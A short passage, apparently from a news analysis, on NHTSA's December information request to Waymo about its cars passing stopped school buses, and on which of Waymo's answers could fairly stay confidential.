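NHTSA has asked for almost everything in the last column. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, requests every test and simulation related to the problem, including drafts, and the rules by which a car or a remote agent may decide to pass a bus. It also asks how Waymo decides to restrict operations, which software each car had been running, and how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. If Waymo failed to answer fully, daily penalties could add up to about $139 million.

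Much of what Waymo sent back may deserve to stay confidential, such as videos of children and details of how the software works. It is harder to justify withholding the number of bus encounters by month and city. Those counts would let anyone calculate whether the rate had fallen, and Waymo presumably has them already, since Peña told reporters there were thousands of encounters a week.
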